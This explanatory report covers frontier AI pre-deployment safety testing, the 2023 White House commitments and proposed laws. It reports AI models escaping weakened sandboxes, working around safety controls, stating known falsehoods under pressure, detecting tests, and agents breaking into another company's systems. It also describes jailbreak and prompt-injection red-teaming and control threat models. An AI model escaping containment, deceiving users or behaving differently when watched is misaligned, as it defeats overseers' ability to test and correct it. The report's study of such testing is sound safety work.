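# Pre-deployment safety testing by the largest AI developers: the 2023 commitments and the case for and against a legal duty

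## What is the argument about?

Pre-deployment safety testing means checking an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards before its developer releases it to users. The largest AI developers say they do this. At the White House in July 2023, seven of them publicly promised to do so. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The promises were voluntary and included no penalty for breaking them.

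Since then, legislators in several US states, Congress and the European Union have passed or proposed laws on the same subject. The dispute is over what such a law would change. If the companies already test, a legal duty might only require what they already do. It might also add lawyers, delay and lawsuits to that work.

### Frontier models and the companies that build them

The argument concerns only the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which people in the field call frontier models. A general-purpose model can write, program, answer questions and do many other tasks, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. Definitions of the frontier vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on leading AI companies, includes models whose performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry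 safety group, counts a model that outperforms every other model in wide use for at least 12 months. Both standards rise as the field advances, so a model that qualifies today will later stop qualifying even if it hasn't changed.

Legislators have preferred a number that a company can work out for itself, usually the amount of computation used to train a model. SB 53, California's law on frontier models, applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The text of the law, the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also counts any later training the developer adds to an existing model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same threshold, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

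Training computation is an imperfect measure of a model's ability. Developers now get a growing share of their improvements by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, as *Frontier AI Auditing* points out, and a count of training operations leaves this out. A model could therefore be among the most capable and still fall below the legal threshold.

Both states reserve their heaviest duties for large developers, which they define as frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The leading companies far exceed that. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than sixty times the annual threshold, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). Its quarterly figures for OpenAI add up to about $22.4 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.8 trillion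 and OpenAI at about $1.27 trillion.

Google and Meta build frontier models alongside much larger advertising businesses. SpaceX builds them through the AI division that grew out of Elon Musk's xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that those five and the chipmaker Nvidia met White House officials on 3 December 2026 to discuss their latest set of pledges. Microsoft and Amazon also train their own large models. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu are close behind the American leaders, and it is unclear how an American testing body would compel them to submit anything.

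### From the end of training to release

When training ends, the developer only partly knows what its model can do. Its staff then run capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous, such as give real help with a biological weapon. They also do red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before the company decides on release. If a model is very good at hacking, for example, the developer might make it decline certain tasks for the general public. If it lies or does things that nobody assigned to it, the developer might disclose the problem or postpone the launch.

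Some of the testers are external evaluators, including small nonprofit organisations and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI test their models, and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. In June 2026 President Trump asked developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before wider release. Developers can decline, and his order created no licence or approval requirement, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

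After testing, someone has to decide what to do about the results. Most large developers have a safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangers the company tests for, which results require action and what that action is. Amazon's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires the testing team to report any result above a danger threshold to the senior vice president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leadership then approves the countermeasures and makes what Amazon calls a "go/no-go decision", so everyone involved in the process works for Amazon.

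*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a more demanding way to decide whether to release a system, called a safety case. Other industries already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. The developer has to show why release is acceptable, and test scores alone do not show this.

Many models are released in stages. The company first uses the model internally, then gives it to trusted outside testers, then runs trials that compare versions on different groups of users, then offers it in certain products or countries, and finally makes it generally available. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, found that seven described their stages. A company may therefore use a model for some time before anyone outside can buy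 access to it. California's law treats a model as deployed once a third party can use it for something other than developing or evaluating the model, and has separate provisions for risks from internal use.

The developer usually publishes a system card at launch, a report that describes the tests and their results. NPR found that companies may give little detail about how they reached those results.

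### Four things a law might demand

"Mandatory testing" sounds like a single rule, but legislators have used the idea for at least four different ones.

- A duty to test obliges the developer to run safety tests before release. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have done this. The European Union's AI Act also has obligations around safety testing for the most powerful models, according to AFP (2026).
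- A duty to publish obliges the developer to disclose how it tests and what it found. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to summarise their risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. A system card can serve for the summary.
- A duty to follow one's own rules makes the company's published framework binding on the company. SB 53 has this too: a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework as well as publish it.
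- A duty to withhold forbids the release of a model that fails. Companies have promised this voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 they undertook, in extreme cases, not to deploy a model whose risks they could not bring below a set limit, as ITPro reported in *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*.

Suppose a developer's framework says that if a new model gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, the company will add safeguards and test again before release. A week before launch, a test shows that the model gives such help. A legal duty to test would still allow the launch, because the company ran the test. A duty to publish would also allow it, provided the system card included the bad result. A duty to follow its own rules would force the company to delay, but only because its framework requires a retest. A competitor with the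 same model and a vaguer framework could launch that week. To stop the competitor, the law would need a duty to withhold models that fail a standard set by someone other than the competitor.

Companies can also change their own rules. SB 53 lets a developer materially change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The value of a duty to follow one's own rules therefore depends a good deal on what companies choose to write once they know the text will bind them.

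Proposals now in circulation differ on exactly these points. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, published a plan in July 2026 for a standards body to which developers would at first submit models voluntarily. Later they would have to pass its assessment in order to sell in the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in Congress that same month, would require audits and would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN explained in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

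A legislature can attach an audit to any of the four duties to check whether developers comply. Illinois has a law much like California's that takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### The positions

Supporters of a duty say it formalises what the firms already claim to do. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, called the bill a light-touch measure that "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made", in his office's press release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. In SB 53, the state legislature likewise found that publishing a safety framework was already best practice among the major developers, and that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

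Opponents say that making the voluntary commitments law would add cost and risk even if the tests stayed the same. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told Myrow that SB 1047 would generate lawyers' fees without making AI safer, because developers of a general-purpose technology could not know what the law required of them (*California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, 2024). The Trump administration says that differing state laws create an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

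Both positions could be true of the same law. Anthropic objected to an early version of SB 1047 partly because California's attorney general could have sued a developer for negligence before any disaster had happened, according to Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*. The risk of being sued is an added cost in the strict sense, something a law makes a developer spend or lose that it otherwise would not, and it would arise even if Anthropic never changed a test. The supporters' case depends on whether developers have been keeping their promises, because a law that copies a promise costs a company little if it has been keeping that promise, and otherwise costs whatever the company had been saving by not keeping it.

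The developers are not consistently on one side either. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, but in June 2026 it called for a binding national framework in which CAISI would test the most powerful models before release. The two positions are partly consistent, because OpenAI argued in 2024 that regulation belonged to Congress and that state laws would produce a confusing patchwork. The Decoder suspected that OpenAI was motivated by business interests as well as real concern, since compulsory federal review would favour large, well-funded companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that by the end of November 2026 the leaders of both companies were publicly pressing for tighter rules.

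Some people, including President Trump, think the pledges are enough. On his first day back in office, Trump repealed an order by President Biden that had required developers to share safety test results with the government, and he has described his own approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord that he and six companies signed in September 2026 commits the companies to internal controls and outside audits whether or not any law requires them. It also states that turning these steps into law "may make sense" as the technology develops, according to the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In the Los Angeles Times's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), David Robinson, who had recently resigned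 from OpenAI's safety team, called the arrangement "no substitute for hard law".

Others doubt that the tests are good enough to serve as a baseline. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to generalize results much beyond the specific settings of the test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so their behavior in tests is a poor guide to their behavior elsewhere. Testing time is also short. The nonprofit SecureBio had four business days to examine an OpenAI model before launch, but 20 are often necessary, according to a voluntary standard among evaluators.

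Doubts about the tests can be used to argue for or against a law. One could conclude that a duty to run weak tests would improve safety too little to justify the burden. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, concludes instead that the law should require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be, because at present the companies can almost dictate the terms. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), Emma Hatheway similarly argues that a government review with no consequences for the model is not meaningful oversight.

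### Timeline

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies promise at the White House to test their AI systems before release.
- May 2024: Developers at the Seoul summit pledge not to deploy models whose risks they cannot reduce enough.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump repeals the Biden order on AI.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, effective 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).
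- 2 June 2026: Trump asks developers for voluntary early access to their most capable models.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies and Trump sign the White House accord.
- 3 December 2026: The White House announces that the six will hire external auditors by 31 December.

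## How is a frontier model tested before release?

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public, with safeguards that block some kinds of work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with some of those safeguards relaxed, and only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted have direct access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair runs to more than 200 pages and gives the task, baseline and threshold for many of the tests, so readers can follow the model from its first tests to its release. Anthropic launched its successor, version 5.2, ten weeks later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

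Anthropic tests a model while it is still being trained, using copies called snapshots that it saves at several points. It then judges the risk from both the release version and the trend across the earlier snapshots. The model's knowledge runs up to June 2026, so the finished version was at most about three months old when customers got it.

### Choosing the dangers

A developer first describes how a model might contribute to a catastrophe (a "threat model"), then identifies the ability the model would need to do so. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon. It reaches the upper one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new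 weapon.

Anthropic also has two threat models for autonomy, meaning what a model might do with little human direction. In the first, people rely heavily on a model that can access sensitive systems and hide its actions, and the model uses that position to do lasting damage. In the second, AI takes over or greatly speeds up the work of top research teams. To detect the second, Anthropic checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own AI progress, and whether a model comes close to replacing its senior researchers.

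OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with levels named High and Critical. The companies' 2023 commitments had already named several of these dangers. Both developers state their thresholds mostly in words, so someone still has to judge whether the test scores show that a model could, for example, replace a specialist.

### Measuring dangerous abilities

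A finished model refuses most dangerous requests, so a low score could mean either that it lacks the ability or that it refused to answer. To tell which, Anthropic runs many of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without the training that makes the model refuse. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes this did not affect its conclusions much.

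One of the biology tests consists of multiple-choice questions about virology, many of which involve interpreting an image. SecureBio, the nonprofit that evaluates models for biological risk, built it with the Center for AI Safety. Human experts averaged 0.221, and Anthropic treats any model that matches them as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 0.59, so Anthropic can no longer learn much from the test about whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one. Mythos 5.1 also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer virology tasks, above the threshold of 0.80 for each.

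Anthropic concluded that the model may have CB-1 abilities. It had already treated earlier models that way as a precaution, so it kept its protections in place: programs that screen conversations as they happen, controls on who is exempt from screening, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model.

A third automated test measures whether a model can design DNA that would get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for only one of ten targets, and even a "low concern" rating requires all ten. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it increasingly doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work in a laboratory.

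For the upper threshold, Anthropic relies more on expert judgment. It had specialists try to develop dangerous scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. The reviewers also found large errors of scale and figures the model had guessed. Users who already knew the subject tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. This is a good reason to doubt that the model could replace a specialist, and one of Anthropic's reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

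Cybersecurity tests often compare a new model with an earlier one. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test measures how many of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities a model can find again. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, while an older Claude model, Opus 5.5, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off.

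Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 falls short of Tier 2, the company's higher cyber threshold, which describes a model that can carry out whole operations by itself and invent new forms of attack. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and reviews each new system card, asked what result would have changed the company's mind. He added that he does not know how to find the right answer himself.

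OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after the card for Fable 5.1, reports that GPT-6 Astra did cross the company's equivalent line, the Critical level for cybersecurity. This means that, given the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by encrypting saved copies of the model, monitoring all of its internal work with tools, and pausing noncompliant internal projects until they met the new rules.

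Autonomy is harder to test with a single task, because the danger is that a model could speed up a whole company's work. One kind of evidence is how well the model solves research problems. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems do long tasks on their own, reported that an early version of Mythos 5.2 solved a clear majority of an internal set of problems that represented about a month of unpublished academic work. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate Anthropic's AI research, but was not certain.

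The other kind is the company's own rate of progress. Anthropic combines its models' test results into an index and measures how fast it rises. The threshold is twice the pace from before AI began to help much. Mowshowitz gives the estimate for version 5.2 as 1.88 times that earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Of 100 refits of the estimate, 32 gave 2 or more. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic could not rule it out with numbers like these.

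He has a point, since an interval that runs from well below 2 to well above it supports neither answer with confidence. The outcome then depends on whether the company must show that the threshold has been crossed or that it has not. Anthropic resolved the matter the day after the release, when it disclosed in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, because its policy also covers expected acceleration and it expected this from future models.

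### Uplift trials

Developers run human uplift trials to measure how much a person gains from using a model, which testing the model alone does not show. In these trials, one group attempts a task with the model, another attempts the same task without it, and graders compare the results. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift.

Suppose a developer recruits 20 biology graduates and asks each to plan a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure. It picks ten at random to use the model and the internet, and gives the other ten the internet alone. Specialists then mark each plan as workable or unworkable without knowing who had the model. Two of the ten graduates without the model (20%) and five of the ten with it (50%) produce workable plans, an uplift of 30 percentage points.

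Only seven of the 20 people succeeded, and luck could have put five of them in the model group. If the model made no difference, a random split of the 20 would put at least five of the seven in that group about 17% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they call an effect real, so they would report this trial as inconclusive. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, luck would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 trials.

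A small trial can miss a real danger. Suppose the model raises the success rate from 20% to 50%. By the same arithmetic, a trial with ten people in each group will pass the 5% test only about one time in four, while one with 50 in each group will pass about nine times in ten. A developer that runs the smaller trial and finds "no significant uplift" has learned very little. The smaller the true effect, the more people a trial needs to detect it.

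Some published trials don't score success as yes or no. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, graders counted the critical failures in virology protocols. The mean was 4.3, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's card.

The most detailed human exercise for Fable 5.1 instead compared specialists with generalists, all of whom had the model. Frontier Design Group, an outside evaluator, paired five PhD biologists with experts in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and the other three were generalists. If the generalists did as well as the specialists, the model had presumably supplied some of the expertise they lacked. The specialists scored slightly higher, but independent graders could not reliably tell their plans from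 the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

Seven of the nine participants rated the task impossible without the model, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody in the exercise attempted the task without it. A larger exercise for version 5.2 relied on similar judgements. Mowshowitz quotes the graders' estimate that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These figures suggest that the model saves experts a good deal of time but still cannot produce a plan they believe would work.

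### Attacking the safeguards

Once a developer knows that a model has dangerous abilities, testers check whether its safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests. In version 5.2, when a classifier blocks a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Red-teamers try to find a jailbreak, a way of wording or arranging requests that makes the safeguards fail. They worry most about a universal jailbreak, which works on many dangerous requests rather than one.

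Anthropic told Help Net Security that more than 1,000 hours of testing, including a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find, had turned up no universal jailbreak before the first Fable 5 was released in June 2026 (*Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, 2026). For Fable 5.1, the company reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Such results depend on the testers' effort, since they show that particular people failed to find a jailbreak within a particular number of hours.

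OpenAI uses more automation. It used other AI models to build a fixed set of attacks, half of them generated by an attacker kept out of training, to check that GPT-6 Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar tricks. It also lets attacking programs converse with the model and change their approach based on its answers. If an attacker is allowed 100 attempts, for example, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is a much harder standard than an average, because a model with a 99% chance of resisting each attempt has only a 37% chance of resisting all 100, if the attempts are independent.

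OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers it adds in the finished product. A separate series of tests covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The share of these attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell from about 38 in 1,000 to about 2.

Developers also measure how often safeguards block requests they should allow. According to Anthropic figures reported by Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. The company considers the new safeguards just as robust.

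### Testing the model's own conduct

The tests described so far concern people who misuse a model. Since developers began to let models work for hours on their own, with access to files and other programs, they have also had to check whether a model misbehaves without being asked to, for example by deceiving its user, ignoring a restriction or accessing systems without permission.

Anthropic tests the last of these with a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate a model. The company deliberately weakened the sandbox and wrote more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. A well-behaved model should give up on those. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. That is a large improvement within half a year. However, suspicion of being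 tested appeared more often in the output of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Before release, developers also monitor how a model behaves in ordinary work inside the company. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls or starting helper programs with their permission checks turned off in fewer than 0.01% of monitored cases. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own. According to the card, Mythos 5.1 was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and it more often followed instructions to state things it knew were false when it judged the harm to be low.

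OpenAI took a similar approach on a larger scale, simulating more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work and counting how often a monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The contents list of the full card, which OpenAI published on 3 September, also includes tests with a broken search tool, to see whether the model deceives the user about it, and with a honeypot, a planted opportunity to break the rules during a hard hacking problem.

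### What outside testers can see and do

Anthropic's own staff ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1. The company also gives outside evaluators a version of the model trained to refuse harmful requests, a version without that training, or both. Help Net Security reports that UK AISI, Frontier Design and METR tested Fable 5.2 before release.

Outside evaluators don't always test the version that is released to customers. METR tested an early version of the model that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing the more capable version errs on the side of caution. But Mowshowitz had the impression from METR's findings that it could run few tests of its own and relied on nearly anecdotal evidence. Some of METR's evidence also came from Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

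OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has separate sections on tests by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, a firm that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these testers may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers responsible, depending on the evaluation. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will run two assessments of OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and analyse models while they train. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's staff, but they will publish what they find.

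This is much deeper access than SecureBio had in its four business days with an OpenAI model. In his June order, President Trump seeks 30 days for federal agencies, which would be a large share of the time Anthropic had with the finished Fable 5.1.

Outside testers can influence a release, but they do not decide it. Anthropic considers their findings when it decides whether to launch a model. CAISI cannot block a model either, because developers submit to its tests voluntarily. In tests of Mythos 5.1, for example, an outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox and read files that it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, described it in the system card and released the model.

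### The decision to release

Anthropic assumed that Fable 5.1 had reached CB-1 and judged, with some uncertainty, that it had not reached CB-2. It rated the risk from automated AI research as low. For the danger that the model itself might cause a catastrophe, it raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. In a test of whether the model could run campaigns to influence people, a version without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for manipulation. Anthropic classed that result as inconclusive because models were already scoring near the test's maximum and the targets were simulated people.

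The company then released the model to the public with the biological safeguards of Fable 5, and gave vetted users the fuller version. Specialists write up the findings and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment of risk, according to InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, an unsigned digest of company documents.

Reaching a threshold usually leads a developer to add safeguards and launch. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it released broadly at the Critical level. When tests before the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that jailbreaks worked better on it than before, OpenAI made the model refuse more high-risk requests. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this only partly solved the problem.

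Tests sometimes stop a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 because the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what work it had done. Nearly two months later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). No law or outside body required the delay. OpenAI gave up sales of a finished product because of how it behaved in testing, which is evidence against the view that such tests are only for show.

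Less capable models get a lighter review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, bases part of its assessment on the finding that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Anthropic sometimes omits uplift trials for such models because it doubts the trials would change the result. This saves effort, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one.

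For the most capable models, decisions rest increasingly on judgement. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the card, argues that the checks for CB-2 and for automated research have drifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks". Models keep reaching the top of the formal tests. For example, Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 specialists at modelling and designing RNA sequences. The review reports that the model passed the automated tests for CB-2, but that Anthropic did not consider this sufficient to show that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic may well be right that a narrow design task is weak evidence of the ability to build a weapon. But the company then needs some other result that would show a model is dangerous, and it has not specified a numerical threshold for one.

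### Two system cards compared

The system card is the public's main record of this testing. OpenAI treats its cards as open to revision, and within a month of publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, it had corrected some health-test scores, explained the limits of its alignment tests more fully and added appendices on further products. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) follows an order close to that of Anthropic's cards. It covers the dangerous capabilities one by one, with the tests for each level, and then the threat models and safeguards.

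The two companies differ more in their conclusions. They released their most capable public models of November 2026 eight days apart, and each company judged its own model as follows.

| Danger | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Upper threshold (CB-2) not reached | High level reached |
| Cybersecurity | Tier 2 not reached | Critical level reached |
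| AI research by AI | Threshold not reached at release; company declared it met the next day, because of expected progress | High level reached |

Each developer wrote its own thresholds and measures its model against them, so the table does not rank the models, and the cards cannot show which one is more dangerous. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, may describe a lower level of capability than Anthropic's Tier 2.

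Developers also differ in how they control internal use of their models. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for GPT-6 Astra even before its public launch. The company also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, after its own agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident. Testing only before public release would have come too late to prevent it.

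### What the large developers have in common

Anthropic and OpenAI both write down which severe dangers they test for, measure the model's abilities in those areas, attack their own safeguards, and check how the model behaves when it works alone. They also show the model to some outsiders, decide on the release themselves, and publish a report. Both publish more than most developers. Fewer practices are clearly common among the other large developers. Most have a safety framework, run capability evaluations and some kind of red-teaming, leave the release decision to senior managers, and usually publish a system card, though some cards have come late or with little detail.

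In practice, "basic testing" means this smaller set. Individual companies chose to run the 16-hour exercise with biologists, the 54,000 simulated tasks and the tests before internal use, and they could drop them. Developers share no agreed score at which a model is too dangerous, no minimum number of people in an uplift trial and no minimum time for outside testers. One developer could run its trial with ten volunteers and another with several hundred, and both could truthfully say they had tested their model for biological risk before release.

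## What did developers promise in 2023, and who signed?

On 21 July 2023 the White House published the companies' promises in two documents. A press fact sheet summarises them in a few paragraphs, and *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists the numbered commitments. The documents differ on which models the companies will test and when, so anyone who wants to turn the promises into law has to decide which version to copy.

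### The eight commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders;
2. share information about risks with governments and with one another;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
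5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks;
6. report publicly what their models can and cannot do, and which uses are suitable;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

Commitments 1 and 6 cover testing and the publication of results.

### The promise to test

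Under the first commitment, each company develops a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for all major public releases of new models within scope. It draws on independent experts and gives "significant attention" to five areas of danger:

- **Biological, chemical and radiological risks.** Testers look at whether the model makes it easier to design, develop, acquire or use a weapon.
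- **Cyber capabilities.** They look at whether the model helps people find software flaws, exploit them or run an attack. Companies may still decide to include such abilities, since defenders can use them too.
- **Tools and other systems.** This covers what the model can do once it interacts with other systems, including whether it can control physical equipment.
- **Self-replication.** Testers check whether the model can make copies of itself.
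- **Societal risks.** The examples given are bias and discrimination.

The list does not name AI research carried out by AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic now test for as well.

According to the White House fact sheet, the companies' own staff and outsiders will both test the security of AI systems before the companies release them. The first numbered commitment has no such deadline. Read literally, it would let a company release a model first and red-team it afterward. On any fair reading, the companies did promise to test before release, because the introduction to the numbered text refers to a duty to make products safe before the public gets them, and the sixth commitment mentions adversarial testing "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". But a legislator who copied the first commitment into a bill would have to add the deadline.

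The fact sheet is also broader because it covers the companies' "AI systems" without restriction, whereas the numbered commitment covers only "major" releases of models within scope, and nobody defined "major". Under the fact sheet, independent experts carry out part of the testing, but the numbered commitment only requires a company to draw on such experts, which it might do by asking a few to advise its own staff.

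Neither version sets an amount of testing, so even a very small uplift trial would satisfy both.

### The promise to report

In the sixth commitment, the companies promised to publish a report, of the kind now called a system card, for every significant new public release within scope. The report would include the safety evaluations they ran, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as fairness, the results of adversarial testing, and the companies' red-teaming and safety procedures.

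The companies may leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. This exception is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model helped to plan an attack could help an attacker. But the company alone decides what to omit, and readers can't tell whether it withheld a finding for safety or for its own convenience.

The commitment has no deadline, so a report published months after the model's release would still count. It also applies only to evaluations a company has "conducted", so a company that never ran an uplift trial would have none to report.

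### Which models the promises covered

The July text applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan as examples of that frontier. A new model that only equalled GPT-4 would therefore not be covered, as Scharre, Depp and Fist noted in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a line-by-line commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

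Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Under the July scope, a company well behind GPT-4 would have promised very little. The second-round text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covers models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced existing model.

Suppose a single score could measure how powerful a model is, and the strongest model released anywhere scores 100. A company whose best model scores 60 is about to release one that scores 80. The September scope covers the new model because it beats the company's previous best, but the July scope doesn't because 80 is below 100.

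The July scope can also be wider. Suppose a leading company has built a model that scores 120, which it uses only internally, and now plans to release a cheaper version that scores 110. The July text would cover the release because the cheaper version would beat every model on the market, but the September text would not because the company has already built something stronger. Companies now use some models internally before they sell them, so this could easily happen.

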